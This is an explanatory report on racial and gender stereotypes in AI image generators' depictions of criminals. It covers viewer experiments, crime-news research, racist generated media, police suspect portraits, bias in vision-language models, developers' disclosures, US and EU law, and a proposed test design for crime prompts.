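AlDahoul and colleagues tested whether six pictures can change a viewer's estimate of a percentage. They ran four preregistered experiments, meaning they published their plan in advance. The participants were native English speakers in the United States who signed up through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each person looked at six generated images, answered a few questions about each one and then gave an estimate. Some saw a biased set from SDXL, and others saw a more varied set from the researchers' corrected versions of SDXL. For each question, a separate control group of 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

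| Estimate | Biased set | Varied set | Biased set against control | Varied set against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US chefs, dietitians or journalists who are White | Six White people | One person from each of six racial groups | No significant change | Lower |
| Share of US accountants, mathematicians or tailors who are men | Six men | Three men, three women | Higher | Lower |
| Share of Middle Eastern men with beards | Six bearded men | Men with varying facial hair | Higher | Lower |
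| Share of Middle Eastern women who wear head coverings | Six women with covered heads | Three covered, three not | Higher | Lower |

The varied sets lowered all four estimates, while the biased sets raised only three. One possible explanation for the exception is that people already expected most chefs and journalists to be White. Suppose a viewer starts with an estimate $m$ and gives it as much weight as $k$ pictures. If the viewer then sees $n$ pictures, of which a share $x$ show a White person, a simple rule for updating is

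$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{km + nx}{k + n}$$

In an invented example, a viewer estimates that 70% of chefs are White and gives that estimate the weight of 20 pictures. Seeing six more pictures, all of White chefs, would raise the estimate to 77%. If only one of the six chefs were White, the estimate would fall to 58%. The varied set has the larger effect because it is further from what the viewer already believed. If crime pictures work the same way, a stereotyped set might have little effect on people who already hold the stereotype, and a varied set might have more.

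AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as reduced bias, but lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. A set of images with one White person in six would lower estimates of the share of White chefs, whatever the true share was. The procedure also drew attention to the stereotype by having participants note each person's race, gender, facial hair or head covering before giving their estimates, which few people do when they scroll past a picture. Participants then answered straight away, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted.

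The researchers also told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. The label made no significant difference, but they had planned the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. Neither label presented the pictures as photographs, though many people would take a realistic generated face for a photograph if they saw it online without a label.

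None of the four experiments was about crime. A belief that most thieves are Black is much more likely to affect how a person treats a stranger than a belief that most Middle Eastern men have beards, which someone can hold without thinking any worse of those men.

A second team measured choices between faces instead of percentages. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for financial managers, and 85% of the images showed White men. They then ran an experiment with 100 people. In each trial, participants saw photographs of six real people (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They did this before and after seeing the generated images, which appeared three at a time for 1.5 seconds. A control group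 saw abstract patterns (fractals) instead.

Among people who saw the generated managers, the share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, while in the control group it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1 to 13. The effect is probably real, since a follow-up experiment found it again, but its size is very uncertain. People who saw the images moved only about a ninth of the way from their starting point toward the generator's 85%. Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long the change lasted.

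In another of their experiments, the AI label did matter. Participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw answers from a program that chose "sad" too often. By the last round, people who knew the answers came from an AI judged 61% of the groups sad, while those who thought the answers came from another person judged 55% sad. The correct figure was 50%. This doesn't necessarily contradict AlDahoul and colleagues, because people who see a program's answer have a reason to consider how far to trust it, whereas a picture of an accountant isn't presented as an answer.

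Generated faces can also change how viewers judge real people. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) had 570 US adults evaluate applicants for a customer-service job. Some participants saw 12 applicants with real faces mixed in with several who had very attractive generated faces. They would have interviewed 72.5% of the 12, compared with 77.4% among participants who saw only real faces. They also rated the 12 as less trustworthy.

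This result makes the effect of crime pictures harder to predict. The attractive faces apparently made ordinary people look worse by contrast, so a run of menacing generated faces could make the next real person look more trustworthy. In the experiments on managers and beards, however, viewers seem to have treated the pictures as information about a group. Pictures of criminals could have either effect, or both. A viewer might come to associate Black men with crime in general and still find a particular Black man reassuring by comparison with the pictures.

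### Race in crime news

The best evidence on crime in particular comes from television. In *Prime Suspects*, Gilliam and Iyengar (2000) found that the racial element of local crime news made white viewers, but not Black viewers, more supportive of punitive approaches to crime and more negative about African Americans.

*Where You Live and What You Watch* (Gilliam, Valentino and Beckman, 2002) tested whether the effect depends on a viewer's neighbourhood. In 1997 the researchers set up a mock living room in a shopping mall in the western United States and showed 12 minutes of local news to about 390 white adults. One story was about a cash-machine robbery, a theft of computers or gang crime. Participants saw a mug shot of a Black suspect, a mug shot of a white suspect or no suspect. To keep features such as expression the same, they used software to turn a photo of a white man into a "black"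 suspect and a photo of a Black man into a "white" one.

As the researchers had feared, participants from overwhelmingly white neighbourhoods who saw the Black suspect endorsed more negative stereotypes of Black people, felt less close to them, and favoured harsher explanations of crime and harsher policies. Participants from moderately mixed neighbourhoods either didn't change or moved in the opposite direction. Gilliam and colleagues conclude that living near Black people gives white viewers experience that helps them resist the stereotype. That is plausible, but the researchers could randomly assign only the news story, not the neighbourhood. White people who choose mixed neighbourhoods may already have been less receptive to the stereotype.

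Viewers also supply the stereotype themselves. Gilliam and colleagues report that in Gilliam and Iyengar's experiments, nearly half of the white participants who saw no suspect wrongly remembered seeing a Black one. Hiding a thief's face in a generated image therefore might not stop viewers from imagining a Black man.

Non-white viewers can react differently from white viewers. North Carolina State University's *Depictions of Race on TV News Can Influence Perception of Police* (2015) describes an experiment with edited local newscasts that contained seven stories about criminal suspects. The race of the people shown strongly influenced non-white viewers' support for police. An audit of harm that surveyed only white viewers would miss this effect.

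There is also weaker evidence from a survey by the communication researcher Travis Dixon. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, he concluded that the amount of news people watch explains more than a quarter of stereotypical beliefs, after accounting for education, ideology, neighbourhood diversity, local crime and several other factors. But people who already see crime in racial terms may choose to watch more crime news, and a survey can't fully rule this out.

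The news experiments resemble the case of image generators closely in one respect, because they compared a Black suspect with a white one, and a generator that draws most criminals as Black differs from one that doesn't in the same way. But a mug shot on the news comes with a claim that this man is suspected of a particular robbery, while a generated picture of "a criminal" comes with no claim about anyone, which could weaken its effect. On the other hand, someone looking for an illustration may see 40 generated criminals in ten minutes, while a news viewer may see one suspect in an evening.

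### Racist videos and advertisements

People have also used generators to make racist material on purpose. In 2025, after realistic video generators became widely available, short clips that mocked Black people spread on TikTok and other platforms. Later that year, when a US government shutdown interrupted food-aid payments, generated videos showed Black women complaining about their benefits or threatening to take food from shops. Fox News published an article that treated some of the women as real, then rewrote it.

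The welfare clips could do harm by repeating an old stereotype about Black women and by offering false evidence for it. Viewers can dismiss a clip if they know it is a cartoon, but if they think it shows a real person in a real shop, they learn something false about how welfare recipients behave. The clips are therefore more like the news experiments than like an openly artificial portrait, and are probably more persuasive than one. It is unknown how many viewers believed the clips, or whether the clips changed their opinions of welfare or of Black people.

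AI-generated advertisements have raised similar concerns. Ramesh (2026), in *AI-generated ads raise fresh concerns over racist online content*, reports that a generated YouTube video, presented as a promotion for the self-improvement app RiseGuide, contained racist imagery and mocked people's accents. Google bans advertisements with harmful stereotypes and uses software and human reviewers to check advertisements before they appear. The independent game publisher Finji also alleged that, without its approval, TikTok had run AI-generated versions of its advertisements with racist and sexist imagery. TikTok disputed parts of this account.

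Not all of these cases are evidence of bias in the generator. Someone who asks for a video of a Black woman stealing food has supplied the stereotype, and a model with perfectly balanced defaults would still make the video. The generator makes such material realistic and easy to produce. If Finji's account is right, its case is closer to the subject of the audits, because the publisher asked for nothing racist. So few incidents can't show how common either kind is, since reporters write about the worst examples and nobody has counted the harmless ones.

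### Generated suspect portraits

A skewed default could do more direct damage in police work, where a picture can lead to a particular person's arrest. In 2025, the police department in Goodyear, Arizona, published lifelike portraits of suspects. Its sketch artist had interviewed the witnesses, drawn the faces himself and then run the drawings through ChatGPT. It would be riskier for an officer to type a witness's description straight into a generator.

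As with any open prompt, the generator has to fill in what the description leaves out, such as the shape of the man's nose or ears. Suppose that the witness leaves six details open and the generator has an even chance of getting each one right. If the details are independent, the chance that it gets all six right is

$$0.5^6 \approx 1.6\%$$

Real facial features aren't independent of one another, and a portrait can help without being perfect. But a lifelike picture shows invented details as sharply as remembered ones, so the public can't tell them apart, whereas a pencil sketch looks like an approximation. A man whose nose happens to match the invented one may attract tips that a sketch wouldn't have prompted.

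Other words in the prompt could also affect the image. If an officer includes "robbery suspect" with the description, the generator may add whatever it associates with robbers, much as Gemini and GPT Image altered faces to show a criminal record in the earlier photo-editing tests. If the witness didn't see the suspect's skin clearly, mentioning the crime could also influence the skin colour in the image.

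A portrait may also change what the witness remembers. Many experiments have shown that misleading details people encounter after an event can enter their memory of it. A witness who studies a convincing generated face could later recognize that face in a line-up instead of the one from the robbery. Traditional sketches and composites carry some of the same risk, and a generator lets the witness correct mistakes quickly. It is plausible but unproven that generated portraits add to the risk. Researchers could test this by comparing generated portraits with sketches of the same staged crime and counting the correct and false identifications that follow from each.

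### What other models do with the pictures

Chatbots that accept images can also view generated pictures, describe them, write stories about them and answer questions about the people in them. To test whether these chatbots treat people differently by race, Fraser and Kiritchenko used Midjourney to make 50 sets of four nearly identical pictures for *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). Each set shows a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in the same situation. Ten of the situations could look criminal or innocent, such as a person in a ski mask or a person opening a window.

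Four downloadable models (LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4) first answered direct questions about pictures of people, such as whether the person was a skier or a robber. Their answers did not differ significantly by race. But each model gave only 60 answers per racial group, from being asked about the same 20 pictures three times, so the test could easily have missed a modest bias.

The same models showed more bias when they could write freely. Fraser and Kiritchenko asked them to describe the pictures, invent backstories and speak as the person shown. They then looked for words characteristic of each group, using a score based on pointwise mutual information. In its standard form, this is

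$$\text{PMI}(w, g) = \log_2 \frac{P(w \mid g)}{P(w)}$$

where $P(w \mid g)$ is how often the word $w$ appears in texts about group $g$ and $P(w)$ is how often it appears overall. A word that is twice as common for one group as it is overall scores 1, and a word that is equally common for every group scores 0.

All four models linked the Black man in an orange prison jumpsuit with crime or prison. Three did so for the white man and two for the Black woman, but none did for the white woman. One model had the white woman describe herself as "a hard worker and professional" in her orange suit.

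"Prisoner" is a reasonable description of someone in a prison jumpsuit, so the models weren't wrong to apply it to the Black man. They were biased because they didn't apply it to the white woman too. Gender also seems to matter here at least as much as race, since more models linked crime with the white man than with the Black woman.

Other pictures gave clearer examples of false accusations. mPLUG-Owl described guns that weren't there in pictures of Black people with a baseball bat or a ski mask. Two of the four models sometimes linked the Black man in a courtroom with crime, but none linked either white person there with crime. But the researchers found clear bias against Black men or women in only three of the ten situations, and miniGPT-4 treated only the white man in the ski mask as suspicious. All four models date from 2023, when chatbots that accept images were new.

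More recent models still judge character from faces. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed GPT-4o pairs of computer-generated faces, each pair made up of two versions of one face altered to look more or less trustworthy to people. They asked which person was more likely to be a serial killer, to face arrest for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme, and GPT-4o tended to pick the less trustworthy-looking version. The researchers had dropped questions it refused to answer, so the result doesn't show how often it would answer such questions in general. They also tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only on competence and on decisions such as hiring. These newer models usually showed a stronger bias than GPT-4o.

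Together, these results suggest how a stereotype could pass from one model to another. An image generator could give a "suspect" the features that people distrust, and a chatbot shown the portrait could then label the man dangerous because of those features. Nobody has tested both steps together. A fairly easy test would be to generate faces for "a robbery suspect" and "a robbery witness", crop out the background and ask several chatbots which person committed the crime.

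### What a decisive experiment would measure

To settle how these images affect viewers, an experiment would randomly assign people to see one of four sets of pictures. The first would be a current generator's output for crime prompts. The second would show criminals with the same clothes, expressions and settings, but with race, gender and age matching the population. The third would be the generator's pictures of "a person", and the fourth would be landscapes. Comparing responses to the first two sets would isolate the effect of the skew in race, gender and age. Comparing the second and third would show whether pictures of criminals make people more fearful or punitive regardless of who appears in them.

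The pictures should appear among other material so that participants don't guess the study's purpose. Nieman Reports' *Children and Violence* describes a test that placed a story about a young suspect in a 15-minute newscast with commercials. Generated pictures could similarly illustrate a few articles in a longer news feed.

The researchers would need to ask people both what share of thieves they think are Black and how likely they think a Black man is to be a thief, because the second belief matters more for how people treat strangers.

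Participants may also give socially acceptable answers to direct questions, so the experiment should include a less obvious measure. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) uses one for gender. Participants choose traits that fit their first impressions of unfamiliar faces, and the researchers compare how stereotypically male or female the chosen traits are for men's and women's faces. A version for crime could compare how threatening the chosen traits are for Black and white faces. Participants could also read an ambiguous theft case with a photo of the defendant and decide whether he is guilty.

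The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. An effect as large as the one Glickman and Sharot found for financial managers ($d = 0.46$) would need about 75 people per group. An effect of 0.1, which could still matter across millions of viewers, would need nearly 1,600. The researchers should also recruit enough people from the depicted groups to report their results separately, and question everyone again after several weeks. If the effect had disappeared by then, a single batch of pictures would be a minor concern, though people who see such pictures every day could still be affected.

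## What should developers do, and what does the law require?

OpenAI and Google have tested what kinds of people their image generators draw by default, but their published bias tests give no results for "a criminal", "a thief" or "a terrorist". US and EU law mostly lets companies choose these defaults, because discrimination law covers decisions about real people, not pictures of invented ones. Developers could test crime prompts now with the methods they already use for other prompts.

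### What developers disclose

Developers describe their tests and safeguards in documents called system cards or model cards. OpenAI disclosed skewed defaults early on. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, its "Risks and Limitations" document for DALL·E 2 included the model's pictures of lawyers and flight attendants as examples of bias.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering harmful pictures out of the training data can make a model more biased. For "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women, while the model trained on filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the filter removed more pictures of women because the collection showed women in sexualized contexts more often. A filter for violent pictures could likewise change which groups appear in the remaining pictures captioned with crime words, but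 neither OpenAI nor Google has published a test of this.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people in early users' pictures tended to be white, young and female. In response, OpenAI changed the instructions ChatGPT followed when it rewrote prompts, and scored several setups on how well they followed its guidelines. The setup it launched scored 64.0, compared with 60.8 before the change. A second rewriting step would have raised the score to 77.1. The scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another, but they show that OpenAI knew of a more effective correction when it chose the simpler setup, partly for speed.

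One prompt in that card, "two men chasing a woman as she runs away", comes close to describing a crime. OpenAI used it to check for needlessly sexualized pictures of the woman and didn't report what the men looked like.

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-4o's image generation and from Google's *Imagen 3* (2024). OpenAI used prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". Google made 100 pictures for each of 140 professions and used a separate set of general prompts about people for the last column of the table.

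| Model | Men | Light skin | Prompts that gave only one gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 86% | 90% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 59% | 54% |
| Imagen 2 | 70% | 71% | 50% |
| Imagen 3 | 64% | 59% | 15% |

Both companies' newer models produced more varied outputs. The companies' results can't be compared directly because they used different prompts and skin-tone categories. The two OpenAI cards also seem inconsistent about DALL·E 3, which drew mostly women for early users but 86% men in the later test. The later test used different prompts and came after the change to prompt rewriting, and either could explain the reversal.

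Overall shares can also hide very lopsided results for individual prompts. OpenAI measured balance with Shannon entropy, which for two genders is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of men. It is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 for an even split. If GPT-4o had drawn 79% men for every prompt, the entropy would be 0.74. OpenAI reported 0.27, which is what a 95-to-5 split would give. The company apparently averaged the results for separate prompts, many of which gave nearly all men or nearly all women. An overall racial share could hide a skewed crime prompt in the same way.

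The last column of the table has a different weakness, because OpenAI counted a prompt as varied if even one of 20 pictures differed from the rest. A model that drew 95% of its criminals as Black would pass that test 64% of the time, since $1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$.

More recent cards contain fewer demographic results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test with 10,056 generated images, in which an automated grader combined ten verdicts to judge possible policy violations. Neither that card nor the one for Images 2.5 reports the race, gender or age of the people drawn. OpenAI's summary of its card for Images 2.6 lists capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance, but not demographic bias.

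Google's disclosures have also become less detailed. The *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) says that specialized teams evaluated representation but gives no results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) rank the models on tasks such as editing and infographics. Neither reports results on representation, and both refer readers to the underlying language models' cards for more on safety. The cards for downloadable models such as Stable Diffusion 1 and FLUX.1 [dev] warn briefly about social bias without measuring it.

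This loss of detail matters because defaults can change between versions. In OpenAI's own test, 67% of the people GPT-4o drew were White and 19% were Black. Less than a year later, GPT Image 1.5 drew almost only White people in Balestri's test. Balestri used different prompts, so the default may not have shifted that much, but OpenAI could find out by repeating its test on the newer model. The number of images also matters. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports a total of 4 billion a week. Even if only one in 100,000 came from a crime prompt, that would be 40,000 a week.

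### Four options for developers

A developer can test its defaults and publish the results, balance the defaults, follow the prompt and leave the rest to users, or restrict certain requests. Most companies already combine some of these options.

Mucher and colleagues make the best case for testing image generators and publishing the results. Schools and companies that buy these generators may want different things. One school district might want pictures that match the local population, while another might want to show more Black lawyers than there currently are. With published measurements, each buyer can decide for itself, so the auditor doesn't have to define fairness for everyone. The weakness of this approach is that publishing measurements doesn't by itself change the pictures a generator makes.

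OpenAI has been the most explicit defender of balanced defaults. In the DALL·E 3 card, the company said it had chosen to show a broader range of people when a prompt doesn't specify the makeup of a group. It acknowledged that rewriting a prompt can change its meaning or introduce new biases, and that early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human features to things that weren't human. OpenAI also accepted that its defaults might not match the population of any particular country, and by 2025 it aimed to eventually adapt them to the user's location.

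Google defends following the prompt in its Imagen 3 report, pointing out that a model that refused every request would break no content rules but would be useless. OpenAI similarly notes that users can describe the people they want or change their personalization settings. Following the prompt works well when someone asks for "an elderly white burglar", but not when the prompt leaves the person's appearance open, so Google also tries to vary the people its model draws.

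The case for restricting requests rests on an argument by Bianchi and colleagues that some prompts ask for traits no face can show. If they're right, even a perfectly balanced set of "criminal faces" would spread the idea that criminals have a recognizable look. Their policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), concludes that technical fixes are insufficient and calls on policymakers to support research that combines technical tests with an understanding of social power. But a ban on such prompts would have the drawbacks of any refusal, especially for novelists and film-makers.

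Testing should probably come first, because a company can't tell whether a balanced default works for "a thief", or whether a restriction has shifted the skew to other prompts, unless it counts the people in the pictures. Testing is also the only option that doesn't affect what users get.

### Is a corrected default political?

Critics of balanced defaults argue that a company imposes its politics on users when it changes the race of the people in their pictures. This objection became famous in 2024, after Google's image generator produced pictures of racially varied German soldiers. It is strongest when the prompt has a factually correct answer or the company hides the change.

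Developers can largely avoid historical inaccuracies when they make results more varied. OpenAI tested prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which varied results would be wrong, and found that GPT-4o's pictures matched the expected people 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. GPT-4o also gave more varied results for open-ended prompts.

The usual reply to the critics is that an uncorrected default also reflects a choice. OpenAI's filter was meant to remove harmful pictures, but it also caused most of the female chief executives to disappear from the model's output, which presumably nobody at the company intended. An image generator has no untouched state to return to, because its developers choose the training pictures, the filters, the captions and the strength of guidance.

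This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify every correction. People who accept an accidental skew may reasonably object to a deliberate target, especially a secret one. People also disagree about whether a model should mirror the world as it is or show a more equal one, and measurement can't settle that. Developers could address the secrecy by showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them turn the rewriting off, but the disagreement about the target would remain.

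### US law

US discrimination law mainly governs how organizations treat real people. Mucher and colleagues explain that evidence of an employer's bias against "ethnic" names can support a discrimination claim. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Neither rule covers a picture of an imaginary thief, but they could apply if an employer rejected an applicant because a model judged that his face looked criminal.

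A person shown committing a robbery in a fake picture may be able to sue for defamation. But US courts rarely let members of a large group sue over a statement about the whole group, so a Black man almost certainly can't sue over how a generator draws thieves in general.

A law requiring companies' image generators to depict criminals in fixed racial proportions would probably fail under the First Amendment's free speech protections. Mucher and colleagues argue that such a law could force a company to express a message it would not otherwise choose. Courts would uphold it only if the government showed that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is very hard to do.

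They also cite the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on admissions at Harvard, in which the Court called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional". That precedent fits less well because the case was about how a university distributes places among real applicants, and nobody loses a place when a generator changes the people it depicts. In addition, the constitutional guarantee of equal protection restricts governments, so it doesn't prevent a private company from balancing its own pictures.

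A duty to publish facts has a better chance in court. Mucher and colleagues contrast two recent cases:

- In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court objected to a California rule that made companies assess whether their content could harm children, because it turned them into censors for the state.
- In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2025), a federal court declined to block a rule that made platforms disclose how their algorithms provide content.

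Requiring a company to report that 55% of the criminals its model depicted looked Black resembles the Texas rule, while requiring it to assess whether those pictures harm society is closer to the California one. However, neither case was about image generators, and a company could argue that classifying imaginary people by race is itself an opinion.

The federal government has more freedom to set conditions on the models it buys. President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed in July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. One of its examples of what to avoid is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. It also counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of the diversity policy it opposes. In December 2025, the White House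 budget office issued guidance on writing these principles into contracts.

The order defines language models as models that produce natural-language responses, so it would probably cover a chatbot that also makes pictures, but not a stand-alone generator such as SDXL. It doesn't restrict what companies sell to the public or require anyone to test for racial stereotypes. In a product for federal agencies, a hidden instruction to vary the race of criminals would be risky. A visible setting would be safer, because the order exempts judgments that users request or can readily see.

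The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, comes closest to addressing stereotyped pictures directly. Its 2024 guidance on generative AI lists "harmful bias or homogenization" among the main risks. One example is that image generators show too few women and members of racial minorities as judges and chief executives. The guidance recommends measuring stereotypes in a system's output, but it is voluntary. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's broader risk framework.

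### EU law

The EU's AI Act doesn't ban stereotyped pictures of invented people or set a permitted level of bias, and its duties for general-purpose models affect such pictures only indirectly. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025 and, under the European Commission's guidelines, can cover large text-to-image models. Developers must publish a summary of their training content and keep technical documentation for regulators. Where applicable, the documentation must cover the methods they used to detect identifiable biases in the data. Regulators could ask how a developer checked its crime pictures, but the public has no right to see the answer. Models under a free and open-source licence are mostly exempt from the documentation duty.

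The Act also requires providers to add machine-readable marks to synthetic images. This rule was due to apply from August 2026, though the Commission had proposed extra time for generators already on the market. OpenAI already adds provenance data and an invisible watermark to its pictures. Such marks help software recognize a fake, but they don't change whom the picture shows. Even a visible label might not weaken a stereotype, since an AI label made no significant difference in AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments.

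People who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The definition covers only content that resembles existing people, places, objects or events, so a fake photo of a neighbour robbing a shop could qualify, but a portrait of an invented thief usually wouldn't.

The Act's strictest rules on biased data apply to high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and policing. The rules protect the people these systems help make decisions about. They were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

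### What a crime-prompt test would report

A useful test would give separate results for each crime word, include fraud and embezzlement as well as street crime, and use several neutral prompts in the same template for comparison. If a group makes up a share $p_1$ of $n_1$ crime pictures and $p_0$ of $n_0$ neutral ones, the margin of error on the difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}$$

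With 500 pictures per prompt, the margin of error for the difference between two prompts is at most about 6 percentage points. Ten crime prompts and ten neutral prompts would take 10,000 pictures, slightly fewer than OpenAI generated to check Images 2.0 for policy violations.

For each prompt, the developer should publish:

- the share of requests that produced a refusal, a hidden face or a visible face
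- the perceived race, gender and age of the visible people, separately and in combination
- how often human raters agreed with one another and with the software, for each category
- clothing, expression and setting, since a model can balance race and still make only some groups look menacing
- the model version, date, language and country of the test.

Agreement with human raters matters for each category because errors can favour one label over another. When Mucher and colleagues used Gemini to label race, it tended to label people Hispanic when human raters had labelled them White. In a crime test, that error could make an image generator falsely appear to associate Hispanic people with crime.

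The test should also measure how alike the people in the pictures look. Mucher and colleagues calculate a homogeneity gap, the average similarity between pictures within a group minus their average similarity to pictures of other groups. For faces labelled Black in Flux Schnell's pictures, the gap was 0.110. A developer could calculate the gap for the prompts "a thief" and "a person" to see whether the crime word makes members of a group look more alike.

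Developers can also measure how the skew changes inside the product, which outsiders can't. They could report results for the image model alone, with prompt rewriting added, and with all filters switched on as well. If the share of thieves shown as Black fell from 50% to 20% after rewriting but rose to 30% after filtering, the company would know that its filters needed attention.

Mucher and colleagues warn against reducing such results to a single score, because that would lose the details that make them useful. They also argue that audits without a factual benchmark are easier to dismiss as advocacy for racial balancing. Crime-prompt tests have no such benchmark, so testers should present the model's results for neutral prompts as a comparison, not a target.

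A developer could still train its model to do well on the published prompts and leave similar ones uncorrected. In some of its tests of Imagen 3, Google guarded against this by having a team outside the development group use prompts that the developers hadn't seen. Whoever runs a crime-prompt test could similarly publish some prompts and keep others secret until the next version.
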